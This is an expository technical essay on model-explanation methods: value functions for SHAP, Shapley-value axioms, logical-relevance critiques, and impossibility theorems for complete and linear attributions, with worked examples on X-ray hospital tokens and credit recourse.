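Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry and based SHAP on efficiency, zero credit for missing features, and *consistency*, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or grows. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the Shapley value is not the only method that satisfies these three axioms. Adding the features in one fixed order and crediting each with the change it makes also satisfies them. If $f = x_1x_2x_3$, all three features equal 1, and 1s are rare in the data, this method gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature comes last, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

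### Three ways to leave a feature out

A network has no output for a group of features, because it needs all its inputs every time it runs. Someone therefore has to define $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known, and Shapley's axioms give no guidance on how. Three definitions are common. Write $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, $x'$ for a baseline input, and $X$ for a random input from the data:

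$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The baseline version fills each gap with a fixed value. The interventional version fills the gaps with values from randomly chosen cases in the data, whatever the known features are, and averages the outputs. The conditional version also averages over the data, but only over cases that match the input on the known features. (At the empty group, $v$ is now the baseline or average output instead of zero. Subtracting that constant from every $v(S)$ restores Shapley's convention and changes no attribution.)

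If the hospital token on a chest X-ray is hidden, the interventional version would replace it with tokens from random patients' X-rays. The conditional version would use tokens that fit the rest of the image, which would nearly always come from the correct hospital.

If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional versions agree. Otherwise they generally don't, and Sarpong and Commey describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue the ways researchers had applied the Shapley value to models, including one that retrains the model on every subset of the features, and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That slightly overstates the problem, since the theorem still fixes the attributions once $v$ is chosen. But each version is the only method that satisfies the axioms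 for its own value function, so uniqueness can't be a reason to prefer any of them.

Even small differences in the definition can change the attributions. Suppose two binary features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the model is $x_1x_2$. At the input (1, 1), each feature's interventional attribution is 0.25 if the missing values come from the same case, but 0.375 if each missing value comes from a different case, as in an earlier method called Quantitative Input Influence.

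The name SHAP can refer to either the conditional or the interventional version. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional value function, but their software estimated that function by assuming independent features, and so computed the interventional one. Sundararajan and Najmi use the name for the conditional version, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses it for the interventional one.

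### Two features that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case in which the versions conflict. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so its output doesn't depend on the second feature. In the data, the two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Baseline (0, 0) | Interventional | Conditional |
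|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attributions** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The interventional and conditional columns differ in one entry. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the interventional version draws $x_1$ from the whole dataset and gets an average output of 0.5. The conditional version uses only cases where $x_2 = 1$. In those cases $x_1$ is also 1, so the average is 1.

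The two features can arrive in either order. In the interventional game, $x_1$ adds 0.5 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing. In the conditional game, whichever feature arrives first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. The conditional game therefore gives $x_2$ half the credit, even though the model's output depends only on $x_1$.

The Shapley value still satisfies the dummy axiom here, because the axiom applies to the game $v$, and $x_2$ is not a dummy in the conditional game, where it adds 0.5 when it arrives first. The two features are interchangeable in that game, so Shapley's symmetry axiom requires the equal split. The auditor, however, cares about the model $f$, in which $x_2$ is a dummy. In the interventional and baseline versions, a feature that $f$ never reads adds nothing to any group, so a dummy of the model is always a dummy of the game. A non-zero attribution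 in either version therefore proves that $f$ depends on the feature, but a non-zero conditional attribution does not.

The conditional attributions would be the same if the model were $f = x_2$. More generally, they depend only on the model's outputs on inputs that occur in the data. If the hospital token always accompanied some other mark of the hospital, an auditor could not use conditional SHAP to determine which of the two the network uses.

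Sundararajan and Najmi respond by stating the axioms as requirements on the model instead of the game. With continuous features, infinitely many methods then satisfy the original four axioms, so the paper adds affine scale invariance and *demand monotonicity*, which requires that raising a feature never lowers its attribution if the model's output never falls as that feature rises. Subject to some technical conditions, the baseline version is the only method that satisfies all six, but the user must still choose the baseline.

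### The case for intervening

Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is correct. They distinguish a patient's features from the numbers fed into the model. The features may influence one another in the world, but the input numbers are the only causes of the model's output, and an experimenter can set one without changing the rest. If someone sets the inputs in $S$ and lets the others vary as they usually do, the expected output is exactly $v_{\text{int}}(S)$, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how the features cause one another. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computed the right quantity even though their theory wrongly called for the conditional version, and changing the software to estimate the conditional version more accurately made it worse.

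Their experiments support the interventional version less strongly than their argument does. They tested both versions against known answers on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion-sensor recordings, and the interventional version had smaller errors. But the known answer was $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, which is the interventional attribution for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how accurately the software estimates that attribution, but can't show that it is the right one to use.

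The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. In the example of the two equal features, it evaluates the model at (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which a third feature is always the product of the first two. Nearly every input that the interventional version assembles breaks that rule, and the model was never trained on such inputs.

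For $f = x_1$ this does no harm, but consider

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The bracket is zero on every input in the data, so $h$ and $f$ agree there. At (1, 1), however, the interventional attributions are (5.5, −5) for $h$ and (0.5, 0) for $f$, while the conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25) for both. The values 5.5 and −5 describe nothing that will happen if the two features are bound to stay equal, but the −5 is a useful warning if a software update could change one without the other.

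Someone who wants a model to look fair can also exploit these artificial inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the inputs that SHAP's software feeds them, so the attributions don't reveal the discrimination.

### The case for conditioning

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, defend both versions for different purposes. They describe the interventional version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data".

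For the first purpose, they trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. As with the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, this result is nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly the feature's interventional attribution.

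In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one because it gave some of the credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. That makes it more useful to a biologist who is choosing which genes to test next and doesn't care which ones this particular regression uses.

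Elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights across correlated features, similarly recovered more of the genes when paired with interventional attributions. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

The conditional version shares credit between correlated features. Chen and colleagues use the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ with normally distributed features that have mean zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), if $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the attributions are $1$, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the attributions of $x_2$ and $x_3$ both approach 2.5, even though their weights are 2 and 3.

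Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional SHAP to look for bias. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. The model had no access to body mass index, but conditional SHAP still assigned it credit because it is correlated with the other features. In the same way, conditional SHAP might reveal that a model uses permitted features as stand-ins for a forbidden one.

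Credit from conditional SHAP for the token that identifies the hospital suggests that a model uses the token, but doesn't prove it. Imagine a perfect pneumonia detector that uses only the lungs, running on the X-rays that Zech and colleagues collected. Its average score would be far higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH because pneumonia labels are far more common there. Knowing the token would therefore change the expected score a great deal, so conditional SHAP would credit the token even though the model doesn't use the hospital.

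### Sparse data and longer lists

The conditional version is also hard to compute. It needs the average output for every combination of known features, and real datasets rarely contain enough matching cases. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if someone computes these averages directly from the training data, and no other case shares any of the input's feature values, all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Any single feature is then enough to identify the case, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. A tiny amount of measurement noise is enough to make the attributions equal in this way.

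In a test on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, conditional SHAP also assigned credit to the seven unused ones. Treating nearby values as matches reduced the sensitivity to noise, but the attributions then depended on how close two values had to be to count as a match.

Another difficulty is that attributions depend on which features are included. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature. Let A and B be independent binary features, each 1 half the time, and let the model output 1 only if both are 1. At the input (1, 1), A and B each get an attribution of 0.375. Now add C, which always equals B, and leave the model's outputs on real cases unchanged. A gets 0.417, and B and C get 0.167 each. B has lost more than half its attribution, and B and C together have less than B had alone. If B were a protected characteristic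 and C a proxy for it, two auditors could report different amounts of influence for the same model because only one of them included C.

Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that the conditional version violates linearity also comes from changing the list of players; linearity holds when the list stays the same. In their example the input is $x = y = 5$, a combination that almost never occurs in the data. For $y^2$, with $y$ as the only player, $y$ gets 22.5. For $x$, $y$ is not a player and gets nothing. For $y^2 + x$, with both features as players, $y$ gets 13.25 instead of the 22.5 that linearity would require. But if both features are players in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to the 13.25 it gets for $y^2 + x$.

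Some researchers use causal knowledge to decide how correlated features should share credit. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) gives up symmetry and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the equal-pair example, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the attributions become (0.5, 0). If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they become (0, 0.5), so all the credit goes to $x_2$, which the model never reads. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function so that setting one feature also changes the features it causes. Both methods may suit someone who asks where an outcome came from, but they don't test which inputs the model reads.

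### Whose question does the average answer?

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the attributions would answer a question anybody has, even if everyone agreed on a value function. One candidate question is why the model gave this output rather than the average one, but the average output may never occur. In the equal-pair example, the average is 0.5, although the model outputs only 0 or 1.

A single contribution measures something clear, such as how much the output changes when one feature moves from its baseline value and the others stay at theirs. The Shapley value of a feature averages $2^{d-1}$ contributions, one for each group of other features it could join, and this average may not measure any of the things the individual contributions measure. For example, suppose a model outputs the product $x_1x_2$ of two independent features that each average zero. For the input (100, 0.01), the output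 is 1 and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5, although one input value is ten thousand times the other.

People who want to act on an explanation may go wrong even with a single feature. Kumar and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

with $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, the average score is 0, and so the attribution is +2. It would be natural to conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but any change to $x$ lowers it.

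The general complaint can be answered, because a Shapley value is a definite quantity, the expected change in $v$ when a feature joins a randomly assembled group. But most users take it to mean something else. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and co-authors, which found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to judge whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Logical relevance

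Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors have made a different criticism, which applies even when the features are independent and the interventional and conditional versions therefore agree. It uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their input values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that is no longer sufficient if any member is removed.

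Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and non-zero for an irrelevant one, even in the same prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a small classifier. It has two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a third, $x_3$, that can be 0, 1 or 2. Its classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. If $x_1 = 1$, the class is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the class is 0 except at two points, neither of which has $x_3 = 2$. The point with $x_2 = 1$ is in class 7, and the point with $x_2 = 0$ is in class 4.

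The input (1, 1, 2) belongs to class 1. Fixing $x_1$ alone guarantees that class, and fixing only the other two features does not, so $x_1$ is the only relevant feature.

For the Shapley values, treat all twelve combinations of feature values as equally likely and average the class numbers. The average is 17/12 with nothing known, 5/3 with only $x_2$ known, and 1/2 with $x_3$ known, whether or not $x_2$ is. Once $x_1$ is known it is always 1. So

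$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\bigl(1 - \tfrac{17}{12}\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(1 - \tfrac53\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac13\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) = 0.$$

The same calculation gives 1/12 for $x_2$ and −1/2 for $x_3$, so the two irrelevant features receive all the attribution, while the one feature that determines the class receives zero.

Part of the problem is that the calculation treats class numbers as quantities. Swapping the labels 4 and 7 changes the attributions to 1/12, −1/12 and −5/12, although the classifier still sorts its inputs into the same groups. Explaining the score for a single class is closer to how people normally use SHAP on classifiers. The score for class 1 is 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0 otherwise, and its attributions are (1/2, 0, 0), which fully agree with relevance.

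But the problem also arises for models whose outputs are quantities. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) use a model of two binary features that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output. Yet $x_1$ contributes 1/4 when it is added first and −1/4 when it is added second, so its attribution is 0, while $x_2$ gets 1/4. The same group constructed continuous examples in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), so the effect isn't limited to models with few possible inputs.

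A defender of SHAP can reply that Shapley values were never meant to track logical relevance, since none of Shapley's axioms requires it. Létoffé and colleagues add it as a requirement on the value function, and they call a score misleading when it violates that requirement. In the two-feature model, learning that $x_2 = 1$ while $x_1$ is still unknown raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and the Shapley value correctly counts this as a contribution. The defender is right about what SHAP measures, but also concedes what matters to an auditor, which is that the attributions suggest the opposite of how the model behaves at this input, where changing $x_1$ would change the output and changing $x_2$ would not.

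### The corrected scores

The critics have changed their diagnosis over time. Marques-Silva and Huang, in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), called Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed, and suspected that the formula counts groups of features that it should leave out. By *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva and his co-authors blamed only the value function. They now keep Shapley's formula and use

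$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the three-feature classifier, the attributions become (1, 0, 0). Fixing an extra feature can never undo a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. A feature therefore gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, which makes a zero much more informative than one from SHAP. However, the scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

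An attribution of zero still applies only to the input being explained. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) gives the example of a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 if any of them is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 1), the fourth feature gets all the credit, and he calls the other three "absolutely unimportant". This is true only while the fourth feature stays at 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0), changing any of those three changes the prediction.

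Checking a guarantee over every possible input is hard for large models, so the group's software, nuSHAP, can check it over a sample instead. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.05 for boosted trees on one of the larger tables, and 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, which is too strong for the small datasets. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two programs score different games.

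Using a sample brings back the problem of the missing feature. nuSHAP allows the training data to serve as the sample. If $f = x_1$ and the two features are always equal in that data, every case with $x_2 = 1$ has an output of 1, so within the sample fixing $x_2$ guarantees the prediction just as well as fixing $x_1$ does. The corrected scores are then (0.5, 0.5), and $x_2$ again gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Checking all four possible inputs would give scores of (1, 0), because they include the input (0, 1), where the output is 0.

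## What would happen if the input changed?

A rejected borrower who gets an attribution wants to know what to change before applying again. The auditor wants to know whether the pneumonia score would fall if someone put an NIH token on a Mount Sinai X-ray. Both questions are about counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the model would output if a given feature of the input changed. A positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output.

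*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, proves that this reading has no general justification. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, then in the worst case no test based on a complete and linear attribution method, such as IG or SHAP, can beat random guessing at telling two local behaviours apart.

### Two models with the same attribution

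Take a single feature $t$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and compare two models:

$$A(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le 1 \\ t - 1 & t > 1 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad B(t) = \begin{cases} 2t & t \le 1 \\ 3 - t & t > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, any complete method, including IG and the Shapley value, must give it an attribution of 1 in both models. But if the feature increases from 2 to 2.5, A's output rises to 1.5 and B's falls to 0.5.

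The attribution of 1 is correct in both cases, because moving the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. But it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the input. B's output rises to 2 and is falling by the time it reaches the input. IG averages the slope near the input with the slopes along the rest of the line. In B the slope is 2 for the first half of the line and −1 for the second, which averages ½, and A's slopes of 0 and 1 also average ½. The plain gradient at the input differs between the two, at 1 for A and −1 for B.

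The problem comes from combining completeness with a distant baseline. With a baseline of 1.9, the attributions would be 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, which have the right signs. But a closer baseline helps only if the function doesn't change direction between the baseline and the input, and a network can change direction almost anywhere.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, an earlier paper by Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), considers models made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. It proves that an attribution cannot, in general, be complete if it depends only on the weights and offset of the piece containing the input. The plain gradient depends only on that piece, whereas IG is complete.

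### The theorem and its proof

Suppose someone wants to tell which of two behaviours a model has near the input, such as "raising the feature raises the output", as in A, or "raising the feature lowers the output", as in B. A test is any rule, possibly randomised, that takes the attributions and reports one of the two behaviours. Bilodeau and colleagues define a test's *specificity* as the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it correctly reports that behaviour. Its *sensitivity* is the same quantity for models with the second behaviour.

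Someone who ignores the model and reports the second behaviour with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$. These add up to 1. The theorem is that every test based on a complete and linear attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

It needs two assumptions. The baseline, or at least some of the baseline distribution, must lie outside the neighbourhood in which the two behaviours are defined. The class of models must also be rich enough that fixing a model's behaviour near the input leaves its behaviour further away largely unconstrained. Neural networks meet the second condition easily. A is a single ReLU unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$, and B can be written with two for positive $t$, as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)$.

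The proof only has to consider models that add up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Linearity lets each term be treated on its own, and completeness then gives feature $j$ the attribution

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

where $X_j$ is the feature's baseline value, fixed or random. Now make $g_j$ follow the first behaviour near $x_j$. This settles the first term. The second term also depends on what $g_j$ does far from the input, and the richness assumption leaves that open, so one can raise or lower $g_j$ out there until $\phi_j$ equals any chosen number $c$. Then build another model in the same way, with the second behaviour near $x_j$, the same $c$, and all the other features' terms unchanged.

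The two models behave in opposite ways but have identical attributions for every feature. A test that uses only these attributions therefore has the same probability $p$ of reporting the second behaviour for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$.

Since $c$ can be any number, the output can rise, fall or stay flat as a feature with a large positive attribution increases from its current value. In the toy X-ray model, IG gave the token credit even though increasing its value would have left the output unchanged.

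For SHAP, the theorem covers the interventional version but doesn't settle the conditional one, because conditional attributions can credit one feature for another feature's term. The basic difficulty still applies to conditional SHAP, since the two versions are the same when there is only one feature, and one can build pairs like A and B for any distribution of baselines.

### How often the sign is wrong

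A worst case could be very rare, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. Across a simple class of polynomials, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the local direction at least a quarter of the time. The proof depends on an unstated assumption that the baseline distribution has a mean of zero.

A quadratic shows how much such a figure depends on the set-up. Let $f(t) = at + bt^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and let the input be 1. The slope there is $a + 2b$. If the baselines have mean 0 and variance 1, the attribution is

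$$(a + b) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[aX + bX^2\bigr] = a,$$

and its sign differs from the slope's in about 35% of models. With a single baseline at 0, the attribution is $a + b$ and the signs differ in only about 10%. Neither percentage describes trained networks, which nobody draws from a distribution of this kind.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They plotted ROC curves, which show how a test's sensitivity and false alarm rate both rise as its threshold loosens. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. On most tasks, the curves for SHAP and IG were close to the diagonal, while methods that examine only the area around the input sometimes did better. Trained networks can therefore behave much as the theorem allows, at least on those tasks.

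Later tests have been narrower. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed attributions for the probe's output. Then they increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

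Averaged over sentences, the sizes of the SHAP and IG attributions correlated weakly with the sizes of the effects, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural one. None of the correlations for direction was distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's plain weights, which are its gradient, had a correlation of 0.41.

Averaging explains much of the gradient's apparent advantage. A linear probe's attributions are its weights times the features' differences from their averages. Over many similar sentences, those differences nearly cancel, so the sign of the average attribution is mostly sampling error. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off instead, SHAP's directional correlation, measured sentence by sentence, was roughly 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.1 for the neural one. Both are still low, perhaps partly because the attributions explain the probe, while the effects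 occur in the language model.

With the neural probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects. Agreement between methods can mislead, though people sometimes find it reassuring. In the example of A and B, all complete methods agree perfectly, but none distinguishes the models.

### Explanations for rejected borrowers

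People act on attributions most often in lending. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and lenders commonly pick those reasons with SHAP or with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near the input. These notices are partly meant to provide *recourse*, by showing applicants how to get a different decision.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, checked whether this works. They trained models on three public credit datasets and took the four highest-scoring features for each rejected applicant, because the American regulator recommends giving four reasons. Then they tried every feasible change to each feature. The table gives percentages of rejected applicants. The last column gives the results when SHAP is limited to features that people can change, which excludes age, for example.

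| Dataset | Model | Could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP's four include such a feature | The same, from changeable features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | Logistic regression | 41.0 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| heloc | Boosted trees | 25.3 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| german | Logistic regression | 74.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| german | Boosted trees | 68.2 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
| givemecredit | Logistic regression | 72.4 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
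| givemecredit | Boosted trees | 76.0 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

On the german data, SHAP almost never identified a feature that rejected applicants would have benefited from changing, though around 70% of them had one. This is partly because only 9 of the 36 features can change. An attribution to age, for example, may be accurate but useless to the applicant. On givemecredit, leaving out features that cannot change closes most of the gap between how often SHAP identifies a helpful feature and how often one exists.

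I don't consider the table strong evidence for the theorem. Logistic regression is linear apart from its final squashing step, so it has none of the hidden changes in direction that the proof depends on, yet SHAP does badly on it too. The theorem also doesn't cover features that fail to help because they can't change, or because no allowed change is large enough to reverse the decision.

The boosted trees' decisions can reverse more than once as a single feature changes. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and changing only that income would get them approved only if it fell by at least 581. An attribution method that gives each feature a single number cannot describe this behavior, whatever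 axioms it satisfies.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every attribution method, including those that are neither complete nor linear. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a helpful change whenever the user has one within reach. For some continuous models, no recourse-sensitive method can produce attributions that change smoothly with the input.

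A parabola shows why. Let $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose a user needs an output of at least 1 and can move $x$ by at most 1. The attribution must be positive at 0.1, where the user can succeed only by increasing $x$, and negative at −0.1, where the user can succeed only by decreasing it. A continuous attribution must then be zero at 0. But a user at 0 can succeed by moving to either 1 or −1, so the attribution there must be positive or negative. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another conflict, which involves ranking correlated features.

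### Does the theorem ask too much?

A reader can accept the proof and still doubt that it matters, first because it concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over whole classes of models, so a test could be right about nearly every network anyone has trained and still score no better than guessing. Whether that standard is fair depends on the claim. A developer who uses attributions to find likely bugs can tolerate failures on unusual models, but an auditor who wants a guarantee can't. This is especially true if the developer had a reason to make the model look harmless, because the proof also shows how to build a model with any attributions the developer wants.

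The richness assumption is harder to dismiss, although it can be relaxed to some purpose. Suppose the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. IG divided by the change in the feature is the average gradient along the line, so it cannot be far from the gradient at the input:

$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

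If the left-hand fraction is larger in absolute value than the bound on the right, it has the same sign as the local slope. For example, with a distance of 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, an average slope of ½ guarantees a slope between 0.4 and 0.6 at the input. The bound is little use for an ordinary image classifier, because the distance from a black image to a photograph is large, and a ReLU network has no finite $\beta$ since its gradient jumps at every kink.

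Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine the same assumption differently in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions a model might be and keep those that match the model's prediction at the input. They then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this last step leaves a set of functions that is less able to fit random labels.

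By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees only if their depth is limited. The SHAP values at an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can keep all of those outputs fixed and still fit any labels on a sample of other points. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is uninformative about models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though it recovers each feature's term exactly at the input.

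By this result, plain gradients are also uninformative unless the function is smooth, so switching to local methods doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. However, this standard is stricter than the one in the impossibility theorem. The gradient does distinguish A from B and correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, but it counts as uninformative because it doesn't constrain the model anywhere else. Günther and colleagues expect that IG might behave differently, since its path crosses more of the input space.

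Some local methods explain a model by approximating it with a simpler one. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that if such an approximation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its error is at least that of the best simple approximation to the whole model. LIME's explanations, for example, hold only in a neighbourhood of the input, and someone has to choose the size of that neighbourhood.

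*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the impossibility theorem assumes too much complexity, and argues that attributions already fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, which it considers more surprising. But its theorems address a different question, whether a sum of separate feature scores can represent what a group of features does together. It also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, overlooking their proposal to query the model directly.

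A remaining objection is that users may not ask local questions at all. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them. A defender of IG could say the same about A and B, whose attributions correctly measure how much each feature raised the output compared with the baseline. I think this defence succeeds for the mathematics but fails for much of the practice. A borrower who asks what to change is asking about their own application, not an average one, which is the mismatch Kumar and colleagues complained of.

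### Changing the baseline or the axioms

If the distant baseline causes the trouble, one remedy is to compare the input with the alternative the user cares about. Belahcen and Mussard do this for counterfactual explanations, which show a person a changed version of their data that would get a different result. Their method divides the change in output, including the part due to interactions, among the features that differ.

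Completeness helps when the question is about the baseline itself, a case the theorem doesn't cover. If the baseline is the same X-ray with another hospital's token, only the token's pixels differ. IG therefore gives every other pixel zero, and the attributions of the token's pixels add up to exactly the change in score from swapping tokens. But the auditor could also get that total by running the model on both images and subtracting, so IG adds only how the total is divided among the pixels.

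*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but applies it to a different quantity. The method perturbs the features slightly around the input and measures how much the output's variance falls when a feature stays fixed. The attributions add up to minus the local variance, so they are not complete in the theorem's sense. Changes to the model far from the input hardly affect them. The paper reports better results than SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data.

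VARSHAP does not distinguish A from B either. Near an input of 2, one model has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of −1. Small disturbances with variance $\sigma^2$ produce an output variance of $\sigma^2$ in both, so the feature's attribution is $-\sigma^2$ in both. The method can show that the model responds to the feature near the input, which SHAP cannot guarantee, but not whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output, because the variance does not depend on the sign of the slope.

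*Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the impossibility theorem as a reason for designing its method for large models to be neither complete nor linear. This is a reasonable response, because the proof of failure doesn't apply to a method without those axioms, but it doesn't prove that the new method succeeds.

### Querying the model

For a specific change, no attribution is necessary. Anyone who can run the model can compute

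$$f(x + \Delta) - f(x),$$

where $\Delta$ is the proposed change. For A and B, raising the feature by 0.5 gives +0.5 and −0.5. Two evaluations settle a question that no complete attribution with a baseline of 0 could answer.

Questions about a whole range of changes take more work. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether *any* permitted change to the token moves the score by more than some amount. Bilodeau and colleagues propose sampling changes at random and running the model on each. If a fraction $q$ of the permitted changes have the effect, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples reveals it is

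$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

This is the test's sensitivity. If no permitted change has the effect, no sample can show it, so the specificity is 1. Sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to more than 1 whenever $q$ is above zero. The theorem rules out such a sum for tests based on complete and linear attributions.

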